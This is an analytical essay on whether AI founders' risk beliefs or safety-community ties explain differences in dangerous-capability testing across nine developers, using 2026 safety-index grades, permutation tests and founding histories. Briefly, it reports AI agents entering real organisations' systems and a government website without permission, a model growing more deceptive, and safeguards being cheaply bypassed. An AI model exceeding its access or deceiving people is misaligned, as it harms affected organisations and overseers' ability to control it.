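Silence is even harder to interpret than public statements. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and according to Reuters reporting cited by the Future of Life Institute, Beijing told the company not to engage with the media without approval, so his silence is almost no evidence of what he believes. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed conference that he was pessimistic about AI's overall effect on society, mainly because it would take over human work. If DeepSeek turned out to do little safety testing, coding Liang as dismissive of existential risk would make founders' beliefs look like a stronger explanation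 for differences in testing than they are. Analysts should leave him out or run the comparison with him coded each way.

xAI has the opposite pattern. The company itself publishes nothing about extreme risks while its controlling owner talks about them constantly.

### How much error unreliable words cause

An analyst who treats leaders' statements as their beliefs, and compares only founders who sound equally worried, can be badly misled. Among the 200 imaginary developers in the previous section, founders' worry explains the whole 36-point gap in testing, and ties have no effect. Suppose that one founder in five says the opposite of what he believes, whether or not he has ties.

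Where founders sound worried, 76.5% of developers with ties test, compared with 50% of those without. Where founders sound unworried, the figures are 50% and 23.5%. The gap is 26.5 points in both groups. Adjusting for statements has removed only about a quarter of the error, and the analyst would still credit ties with a large effect that doesn't exist. Even if only one founder in ten misstates their belief, a gap of almost 17 points remains.

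Adjusting for what leaders say doesn't fully remove the effect of their beliefs, because founders who sound equally worried can differ in what they believe. Among founders who sound worried, those without ties are more often secretly unworried, so they test less. If developers with ties still test more after the adjustment, founder ideology could still be the explanation. This reasoning assumes that founders misstate their beliefs at random. In practice the errors probably follow commercial interest, which could make the bias larger or smaller, depending on whether companies with ties gain from sounding worried.

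### Do statements follow interest?

One common cynical reading of a leader's warning about AI is that it is marketing, because describing a product as dangerous implies that it is capable enough to be useful. Another is that it is a leading company's bid for regulation, because smaller companies couldn't afford the licences and audits that the government would require.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Mensch singled out Altman and Amodei, according to the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026). He called extreme risks science fiction and talk of them a calculated diversion from what he considers the real danger, that a few American companies could shape how people think and vote. LeCun has also warned that stories about existential risk can serve as a pretext for rules that strengthen powerful companies. Constantin (2026), in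 *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, told tech companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic".

But playing down the risk can also serve a company's interests. Hogg suggested that Mensch might do so because he wants light regulation. Constantin notes that Mistral sells businesses systems for monitoring AI agents, so Mensch's claim that agents misbehave because companies fail to contain them also supports the case for a Mistral product. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, reads Zuckerberg's optimism as an attempt to stop anyone holding Meta back while it catches up.

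Lovely quotes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* on a 2014 dinner to which Zuckerberg invited Musk, hoping to persuade him that talk of dangerous superintelligence made little sense. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to get the impression that companies like Facebook would do harm with their sudden push into AI. He could have had this motive and still sincerely doubted the danger, and the researchers he brought along made technical arguments that AI was a long way from superintelligence. Musk told them that he genuinely thought it was dangerous, but Metz writes that nobody at the table could quite tell whether Musk meant it. Analysts working from press quotations will also struggle to tell what founders believe.

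In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, 2024), Lovely answers the cynics by arguing that if warnings about extinction served the industry's interests, its richest leaders should be making them. Most play down the danger instead. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for large AI models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely found only one current head of the largest technology companies, Musk, who says explicitly that AI poses an existential risk.

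This is a good reply to the claim that fear sells AI in general, but a weaker one to the claim that fear helps a few specialised developers. Nvidia earns money from everybody's AI projects, so any slowdown hurts it, whereas a company with the best model might gain from rules that stop others from catching up. Lovely answers the second claim better by pointing out that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 California bill that would have been the first binding AI safety law of its kind in the United States. A company that wanted regulation to shut out its rivals would have been more likely to support the bill, or at least to negotiate over it.

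The dates of the warnings also count against the cynics. Semafor's *Europe should build AI* (2026) refers to the same writer's 2019 observation that many senior figures in AI were already worried, before it was a large industry. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) notes that Altman and Amodei spent the 2010s worrying in public. Both articles concede that business interests may matter now. Musk's warnings go back the furthest, starting nine years before xAI was founded.

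Even early statements weren't free of self-interest. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told Mounk that Musk and Altman planned OpenAI around being safer than DeepMind, and called it "a competitive safety thing". A new lab has to recruit researchers, and a focus on safety can attract them before the lab has a product. I would still trust a warning from 2015 more than one from 2025, mostly because less money was at stake.

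The same comparison can't be made for Mensch, because all of his statements quoted here came after he co-founded Mistral in 2023. Their dates therefore can't help separate his beliefs from his company's interests.

### Altman's change of tone

Altman has made enough public statements over the years to allow a rough test of what they show about his beliefs. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That year he also signed the extinction statement and asked the US Senate for licensing and outside audits. But when asked about his worst fears during his Senate testimony, he didn't mention extinction, and by November he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that "current models are fine".

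Altman's public statements about risk continued to soften. In a September 2024 essay, the only downside he mentioned was changes to jobs. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval for new models would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

The marketing theory predicts that he would become more alarming as he raised more money, but he became less so. He also turned against the licences he had asked for, which the regulation theory doesn't predict. So neither theory explains his warnings well. But the softening does suggest that self-interest pushes his statements towards reassurance. Lovely thinks the pressure came from investors, lawyers and the growing prospect of real regulation.

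In December 2024, Altman said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". OpenAI stood to gain financially from a low bar for AGI at the time. Its contract with Microsoft contained a clause that would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, and the *New York Times* had reported that OpenAI's executives saw this clause as a way to get better terms.

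He may also have changed his mind. Lovely allows for this because the chatbots OpenAI released mostly did what users asked, though Lovely thinks this doesn't show that anyone could control a superintelligence. Public statements alone don't reveal whether a founder became less worried or more careful about sounding worried. The founder-ideology explanation predicts that OpenAI's testing would have weakened only in the first case.

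Amodei's tone on AI risk has gone from gloomy to optimistic and back, while his two estimates of it, given more than two years apart, are close to each other. In October 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. In November 2024 he declined to give a number and said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". In 2026 he was back to roughly 25%, by the Future of Life Institute's account, and was urging other labs to slow their pace. Where a leader has given numerical estimates, they are probably a better guide to belief than the tone of his latest essay.

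### The calls to slow down in 2026

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all these offers depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

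In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for "pacing" AI development, according to Yank-Jacobs. Amodei told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*. Mensch replied to Amodei's appeal with "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei*. Zuckerberg also rejected an industry-wide slowdown, saying that companies could pause on their own and that demand would push them to make AI safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

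Commercial interest and belief predict this split about equally well, so the split can't show which one explains it. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead and wanted a slowdown, while Mistral and Meta were behind and didn't. That fits the reading TecnoAndroid draws attention to, in which the leading companies would like to freeze their lead. But the same people had mostly been on the same sides for years, including when their companies' positions were very different or the companies didn't exist. In 2014, Musk was already warning about AI risk and Zuckerberg was dismissing it.

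A change in one company's competitive position would be more informative. In October 2026 Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* that Meta had reached the frontier of AI, and he still rejected a slowdown. If leaders start to favor a slowdown once they are ahead, his opposition should have begun to soften. This is some evidence that his opposition comes from conviction. But *Mark Zuckerberg affirme que Meta a atteint le niveau* points out that Meta's announcement of its new models contained no benchmark results, so Meta may have been behind, and he may have known it. Meta had also planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure that a slowdown would leave underused. Portfolio's *Kimondta a techóriás vezére* (2026) treats that spending as the business strategy behind his refusal.

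Leaders' calls for a slowdown reveal more about their beliefs when making them carries some risk. A promise to stop if everyone else stops carries no risk if someone is certain to refuse. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) argues that one hold-out is enough to prevent a coordinated slowdown, and that Zuckerberg is that hold-out. Since his refusal, other leaders have been able to support a slowdown with little risk of having to carry one out. They may well be sincere, but a leader who didn't care about extinction could have said the same things with as little risk.

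Acts that a company takes alone are better evidence of belief because the company gives something up. The day before Mensch's remarks about rivals' "negligence", OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it said didn't meet its safety standards. But Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reported that Meta also delayed its Muse model for several months, and that Wang presented this as a safety decision by himself and Zuckerberg. Delays therefore don't separate worried leaders from dismissive ones. A company may hold back a model because it fears lawsuits or embarrassment rather than extinction.

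Accidents may also have prompted the calls. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during tests, and in September an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. Altman may have sounded more worried in 2026 because there was more to worry about. Mensch accepts that the incidents matter, but concludes that his rivals talk about the dangers of AI to cover up their own carelessness.

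The warnings have continued since. On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei discussed AI's risks in his speech and promised to adjust the pace of training and release to safety conditions. Four days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree to limit development based on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models. Hours later Wang wrote that people shouldn't accept AI taking control of society, but he didn't say what the industry should change. Defending Meta's record, he added that Zuckerberg had asked all labs to spend most of their computing power on products for users instead of on making models improve themselves. Following that request would reduce one of the risks that worry Amodei, and it would also suit Meta, which had just launched a popular AI assistant. If controlling founders' beliefs determine how much a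 company tests, Wang's warning should make little difference to testing at Meta unless Zuckerberg comes to share his concern.

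## Nine developers compared: leaders' views against testing records

Developers whose leaders acknowledge extreme risk have better testing records on average than the rest, as expected if founders' beliefs drive testing. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how an analyst classifies one or two leaders, and a developer's home country predicts its record better than its leader's views do.

### How the institute grades testing

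The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is the most useful record of testing across all nine developers. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from press reports, research papers, a company survey, and model cards, in which developers describe a new model and its tests. Seven outside reviewers, mostly academics who work on AI or its governance, then graded the companies in six domains.

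The relevant domain is risk assessment, which has six indicators. Three concern the developer's own work: its dangerous capability tests, how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and whether it ran human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model's help. The other three concern outside scrutiny: whether independent experts reviewed the developer's tests, whether outside testers had access to the model before release, and whether the developer pays people who find ways around its safeguards.

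Each domain grade is the average of the reviewers' grades, and reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. On their scale, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. The scale also covers whether serious harms are under control, so the grades don't measure testing alone.

### The testing records

| Developer | Grade | Model | Dangerous capability tests published by 3 June 2026 |
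|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology, chemistry, cyberattack, AI research, deception, political manipulation |
| OpenAI | C+ | GPT-5.5 | Biology, chemistry, cyberattack, AI research, deception |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology, chemistry, cyberattack, AI research, deception, manipulation |
| Meta | D+ | Muse Spark | Biology, chemistry, cyberattack, loss of control (including AI research) |
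| xAI | D- | Grok 4.1 | Biology, chemistry, cyberattack, deception; nothing on AI research |
| Z.ai | F | GLM-5 | None, apart from one cyber score that it reported as a skill benchmark |
| Alibaba | F | Qwen 3.5 Max | None |
| DeepSeek | F | V4 | None |
| Mistral | F | Mistral Large 3 | None |

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 to nine experts in biology and two in chemistry. They found it good at combining published work but weak at tasks that needed a new approach. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well the model could attack a simulated corporate network. To decide whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on the trend in its models' abilities and on its safety officer's judgement, which outsiders would find hard to check.

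OpenAI had the widest range of outside testers, including government institutes in the US and the UK, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the security company Irregular, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below "Critical" because, in the company's own cyber tests, the model couldn't produce a complete working attack on well-defended real software by itself. OpenAI told the institute that the outside tests finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely, so they offered little protection against anything the model might do inside the company.

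Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattack but not the more serious one above it. It also studied whether conversations with its models change people's beliefs, and found that the odds of a change were up to 3.6 times those in a comparison without AI. Much of the published detail comes from a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Even these three companies left large gaps. None ran a human uplift trial on the model in the table or commissioned an independent review of its own tests, although Anthropic had run an uplift trial on an earlier model.

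Meta found in testing that Muse Spark without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it added safeguards that, by its account, reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. xAI mostly tested Grok 4.1 on existing question sets, such as one on spotting errors in laboratory protocols, and compared the scores with those of other models. It didn't assign Grok 4.1 a risk level.

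Z.ai reported releasing the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but it published no details of those evaluations, so it may have tested the model despite its F.

### A permutation test

Five of the nine developers have a leader who has clearly acknowledged extreme risk: Amodei at Anthropic, Altman at OpenAI, Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Musk at xAI and Zhang at Z.ai. Altman is included despite his softer recent tone because the criterion is whether a leader has ever clearly acknowledged the risk. Leaders at Meta and Mistral play the risk down, and those at DeepSeek and Alibaba rarely discuss it.

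The institute converts letter grades to points, with 2.3 for a C+, 1.3 for a D+, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The five developers with worried leaders average 1.52 points, compared with about 0.33 for the other four.

With only nine developers, chance could easily produce a gap. A permutation test measures how easily, by keeping the grades fixed and shuffling the labels:

1. Suppose leaders' views have nothing to do with the grades. Then the label "acknowledges the risk" could have fallen on any five of the nine developers with equal probability. There are 126 ways to choose five from nine.
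2. The nine developers have 8.9 points between them. The actual five hold 7.6, which leaves 1.3 for the other four, all of it Meta's.
3. Another grouping does at least as well if the four developers it leaves out hold 1.3 points or fewer. That rules out leaving out any company with a C+.
4. Leaving out all four developers with an F costs nothing, and there is one way to do it. Leaving out xAI and three of the Fs costs 0.7, and there are four ways. Leaving out Meta and three of the Fs costs 1.3, again with four ways. Leaving out both Meta and xAI costs 2.0, which is too much.
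5. So 9 of the 126 groupings do at least as well as the real one, a probability of about 0.07.

The link between leaders' views and testing narrowly misses statistical significance, which many researchers define as a p-value below 0.05.

The analyst could also reasonably move Z.ai to the other group, since Zhang signed the call to prohibit superintelligence but the company itself doesn't discuss extreme risk. Four developers would then have the label, and there are again 126 ways to choose four from nine. The four hold all 7.6 points. Only one other grouping does as well, with Meta in place of xAI alongside the three C+ companies. That makes 2 of 126, or about 0.016, and the result now looks significant.

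The points scale doesn't matter much, because any scale that keeps the grades in the same order gives the same two counts. The classification of leaders matters a great deal, as some other defensible choices show:

| Change to the original classification | Groupings that do as well | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 126 | 0.07 |
| Z.ai doesn't acknowledge the risk | 2 of 126 | 0.02 |
| Meta does, because of Wang's earlier paper | 4 of 84 | 0.05 |
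| OpenAI doesn't, because Altman's tone has softened | 33 of 126 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba drop out, because their leaders are silent | 5 of 21 | 0.24 |

Dropping the two silent developers seems fairest to me, since silence is poor evidence of what someone believes. Without them, almost a quarter of all groupings do as well as the real one. An analyst could get a significant result by moving Z.ai, or a non-significant one by moving OpenAI.

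The grades from six months earlier give a result that is no stronger but depends less on how Z.ai is classified. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered eight of these developers, all but Mistral. It gave Z.ai a D+ for risk assessment and xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D each. The original classification gives 4 of 56 groupings and moving Z.ai gives 5 of 70, both equal to one in 14, or about 0.07.

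A cruder comparison ignores the grades and counts the developers that published any dangerous capability tests the institute accepted as risk assessment. Four of the five with worried leaders did, compared with one of the other four. This gap of 55 percentage points is close to the 60-point difference that leaders' worry made among the 200 imaginary developers, so founders' beliefs could plausibly have an effect large enough to mislead analysts. But 21 of the 126 ways to split the nine developers into groups of five and four, or one in six, would produce a gap at least this large.

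### Country and distance from the frontier

American ownership fits the grades better than leaders' views do. All five American-owned developers have higher grades than the other four. If ownership were unrelated to grades, the probability of this would be 1 in 126, or 0.008.

Leaders' views explain little of the difference in grades between developers from the same country. Among the five American-owned companies, only Meta has a controlling leader who plays down existential risk. Its grade is the second lowest of the five, but a company picked at random would have a two-in-five chance of a grade that low or lower. Z.ai is the only one of the three Chinese developers with a worried leader, but all three have an F. Mistral is the only European developer in the sample, so it has no comparison.

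A company's country can't fully explain its testing either. Being American doesn't make a company run tests, but American companies share laws, customers and a pool of staff, and are also the most likely to meet members of the AI safety community. China has draft standards in this area but few binding rules. A draft from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but requires evaluation only of cyber risks. The institute warns that Chinese companies may make few voluntary safety commitments partly because they expect the government to set the rules.

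Differences in capability also complicate the comparison, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in both capability and testing. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in early 2026, and a company with a model like that has an obvious reason to test it whatever its founders think about extinction. Founders' worry may also have contributed to these companies' lead in capability, for example if founders who expected very powerful AI invested in it earlier. Nine developers are too few to separate these possibilities.

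### xAI tests less than Meta

Meta has a better testing record than xAI, even though Musk has warned publicly about AI for over a decade and Zuckerberg has mostly dismissed the danger of an AI takeover. Founder ideology alone therefore does not decide how much a company tests.

The institute cites three pages of xAI's model card for all of xAI's tests, and more than 50 pages of Meta's report. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment. Meta brought in outside testers, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, who finished their work before Meta's own staff used the model widely. xAI's model card names no outside testers. xAI pays people who find conventional security flaws in its products, but explicitly excludes problems with how its models behave.

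Someone who favours the founder-ideology explanation could reply that Zuckerberg never completely dismissed existential risk, since he has said that it makes sense to focus on biological weapons, and Meta's tests in that area were fairly thorough. This is a reasonable point, but it can't explain why xAI did less. They could also reply that xAI may test more than it publishes. It didn't answer the institute's survey, although it had answered for every earlier edition. But Musk controls xAI and could have had the results published, so he has still chosen to tell the public little about whether its model is dangerous, even though he thinks that AI might kill everyone.

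The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which tests little despite its founder's worries. This gives some support to the idea that ties cause testing. But xAI is only one company, and a young one, so it may have had less time than Meta to build a testing programme. Since the winter edition, Meta's grade has risen from D to D+ and xAI's has fallen from D to D-, while the same two men have stayed in control.

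### Z.ai's worried chief executive

Zhang Peng of Z.ai is the only one of the nine developers' chief executives who signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, but their leaders did not. Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risk. Judged by its leaders' statements, Z.ai belongs near the top of the table.

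Z.ai nevertheless told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release. Its only relevant published result is GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. By June 2026 it hadn't published one. The reviewers described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

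Zhang may sincerely want a worldwide ban and still see little point in costly tests at one company that isn't leading the race. A ban on everyone wouldn't put Z.ai at a disadvantage, but a testing programme would take money and staff away from its products.

Z.ai's record may reflect limits on its founders' power more than limits on the influence of their beliefs, since they no longer own the company outright and the Chinese state influences what AI companies publish. If so, the founder-ideology explanation should apply mainly to companies whose founders are free to act on their views. Z.ai would then not count against the explanation, but xAI would be a more serious problem for it, because Musk has almost complete control there.

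### Worry and restraint

Musk and Zhang plainly say the danger is real. It is much less clear whether either thinks his own company should hold back because of it, and an analyst could argue that only leaders who believe both should count as believers.

Moving both xAI and Z.ai to the other group leaves Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the label. This gives the most striking result possible, since only 1 of the 84 ways to choose three developers gives a result this strong. But this regrouping is close to circular, because the main evidence that Musk and Zhang don't hold back is that their companies do little safety work, which includes testing. An analyst who uses a company's lack of testing to classify its leader can't then use the leader's views to explain the lack of testing.

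A fair measure of restraint would have to be based on something other than testing, such as support for binding laws. Musk publicly supported California's 2024 AI safety bill and Amodei came to support it cautiously, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A quarter of all possible pairs of developers have grades at least as good as Anthropic's and xAI's, so support for the bill is weak evidence about a developer's testing.

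Developers' promises to pause don't match their testing records. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four with the best testing records, had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Testing evidently doesn't require much willingness to stop. A company may test only to learn which safeguards to add before it releases the model anyway.

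Test results don't always bind the companies either. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. xAI has risk thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions. It released Grok 4.1 even though the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor in the company's own tests.

The institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It based this on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring public messages differ from their companies' commercial behavior and statements about legislation. At Google DeepMind and OpenAI the mismatch is mostly about lobbying, since both test more than most developers, but at xAI it extends to testing.

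Formal promises aren't much better than leaders' statements as predictors of testing. Mistral also promised a safety framework at Seoul and hasn't published one. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits companies to state-of-the-art evaluations of the most serious risks, yet the reviewers had no dangerous capability tests from Mistral to assess. Meta refused to sign the code and published far more.

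### Limits of the grades

The reviewers knew which company they were grading. Each received the institute's full evidence file, which includes a summary of what every company's leaders have said about extreme risk. A reviewer who had read Mensch's dismissals might well have graded Mistral's tests more harshly, or been kinder to a company whose chief executive sounds alarmed. That would link leaders' views to grades even if their views had no connection to the testing itself.

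The institute also belongs to the community whose influence is in question. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of these reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, which is a common measure of leaders' beliefs. The reviewers still didn't grade generously, since no company got more than a C+ for risk assessment. Their sympathies probably don't affect the order of the grades much, because the largest differences are between companies that published extensive tests and companies that published none.

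Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, because the businesses that use them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. This complaint is reasonable for safeguard grades but less convincing for dangerous capability tests, because one customer's controls don't protect anyone from another person who downloads the same model to cause harm.

Four developers, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the survey, and their grades rest on public documents alone. The five that answered include the four with the best grades, which is true of only 5 of the 126 possible groups of five. Answering the survey therefore predicts the grades better than the original classification of leaders' views does. This may be partly because the answers supplied details that model cards leave out, such as how much access outside testers had. Answering may also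 reflect a developer's openness, which would help explain the grades.

The grades also complicate the larger question of whether ties to the AI safety community cause testing. One of the six indicators is outside testing before release, and some outside testers, such as Apollo Research, belong to that community. A company that invites them gains a tie and a better grade through the same decision, so the two would be connected even if ties had no effect on testing. A study of this question would do better to count only the developer's own tests.

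The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026. New documents could change the lowest grades most, and a single report from xAI or Mistral could change the conclusion an analyst draws from the whole table. xAI's grade rests on a model card from November 2025, and the company has released newer models since. If xAI published enough to earn a C+, the original classification would give 5 of 126 groupings instead of 9, and the link with leaders' views would look significant. If Mistral published enough to match Meta's D+, the count would rise to 15 of 126, or 0.12.

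The grades also do not measure how safe the models are. The research non-profit FAR.AI reported in its July 2026 announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, that it could cheaply get around the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, but not those on the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tried.

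## Founding histories: whether beliefs, ties or testing came first

The 2026 grades describe a single moment, so they can't show whether founders' worry, community ties or testing came first, but founding histories partly can. Dangerous capability tests hardly existed before 2022, and the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about AI and knew people in the safety community years earlier, so testing can't have produced those companies' first ties. It is much harder to tell whether the worry or the ties came first, because the earliest records of both often date from the same few months, and in one case from the same pair of blog posts.

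The table gives the earliest publicly recorded dates for seven developers, though private beliefs, friendships and tests may be older. It leaves out Alibaba, whose leaders have said almost nothing about existential risk, and Z.ai, whose recorded contact with the community starts only with its safety promise in Seoul in 2024 and Zhang Peng's signature in 2025.

| Developer | Founders' first recorded view of the danger | First community tie | First published dangerous capability test |
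|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | 2008, Legg: worried | By 2010 | 2024 |
| OpenAI (2015) | 2014, Musk, and 2015, Altman: both worried | By 2015 | 2023 |
| Anthropic (2021) | By 2017, Dario Amodei: worried | By 2017 | 2023 |
| xAI (2023) | 2014, Musk: worried | 2015 | 2025 |
| Meta (AI lab 2013) | 2014, Zuckerberg: dismissive | Outside testers, by 2026 | By 2024 |
| Mistral (2023) | 2023, Mensch: dismissive | None known | None |
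| DeepSeek (2023) | None | None known | None |

At DeepMind, 16 years passed between the first record of a founder's worry about existential risk and the first published test, and at OpenAI about eight. For most of that time there was little to test, since no model could have helped anyone make a weapon. That doesn't explain xAI's delay. When Musk founded xAI in 2023, he had been worried for nine years and other developers were already testing, yet xAI published its first results two years later, a year after Meta published its own.

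### DeepMind

TIME reports that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three co-founders, was working as a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He took the prediction seriously enough to start a PhD on AI in 2003. Kurzweil is an optimist about AI, so the book probably explains Legg's timeline better than it explains his worry about the risks.

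Legg argued in his 2008 thesis that people should prepare for superintelligent machines to avoid disaster. The Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to start the AI safety community. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, the community's main online forum, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of engineered diseases. Asked how likely extinction was soon after human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He also doubted that anyone could make such a system safe before understanding how it would work, which is a reason for a worried person to build one.

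Demis Hassabis needed the community to reach an investor. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, he spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. He spoke there in August 2010. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Millicosm, summarises the account in Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, in which Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel then supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

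This tie brought DeepMind money but no pressure to be careful. Hodson notes that Thiel had told the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the point at which AI starts rapidly improving itself, would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", according to a passage by Mallaby quoted in LessWrong's *Book review*. But he shared the view, common in that crowd, that AI would be safest if a single team of elite scientists built it.

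Jaan Tallinn was a different kind of investor because he wanted caution. Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, that AI was dangerous. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that he had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor. His fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also advised the founders, but such a small stake gave him little power over the company.

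The clearest sign that DeepMind's founders cared about the danger is that they made an ethics board a condition of selling the company. In January 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up the board. Hodson later described the contract behind it, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind might build. A source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind kept the membership secret, although other AI companies named their board members, according to an article on the Oxford Martin School's site. In the same article, Tallinn stressed how important Google's offer of a board had been to the sale.

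Tallinn may have overstated this. According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis chose Google over a bid from Musk mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power, and the third co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, pushed hardest for the board. The condition still fits founders who were worried for their own reasons, since an investor with 1% couldn't have imposed it. But it didn't lead to early testing, as DeepMind published its first dangerous capability tests ten years after the sale.

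Legg's case also makes it hard to separate founders' beliefs from community ties. TIME reports that he co-founded DeepMind and led its technical safety team, so an analyst could count him as a worried founder, a tie to the community, or both. He brought up the risks in job interviews to see how candidates would react. Lila Ibrahim, now the chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to him made her worry about her children's future, and she later signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

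### OpenAI

Sam Altman's two blog posts on machine intelligence, from early 2015, are the first record of both his worry and his contact with the community. The forum post that reproduces them, *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, calls them some of the clearest explanations of the danger by anyone at a company trying to build general AI. Altman recommended *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's institute, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran what became Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder. He especially thanked Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic.

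Altman may have been worried before he met anyone in the community, but nobody can show that from the posts. The community may also have partly caused his worry.

Musk's worry about AI seems to have started with a developer, Hassabis, who by most accounts told him in 2012 that AI could threaten humanity. Musk then invested in DeepMind, and later said he did so to keep an eye on the technology. He recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014, weeks after it came out, and called AI humanity's biggest existential threat that October. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found.

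By then Musk had tried and failed to buy DeepMind. The LessWrong review describes a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman as guests. The meeting was meant to make DeepMind safer, but it helped to create a competitor, OpenAI, which Musk and Hoffman backed after listening to DeepMind's plans. Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. Altman argued in an email to Musk at the time that if somebody was going to build the technology anyway, it should be somebody other than Google.

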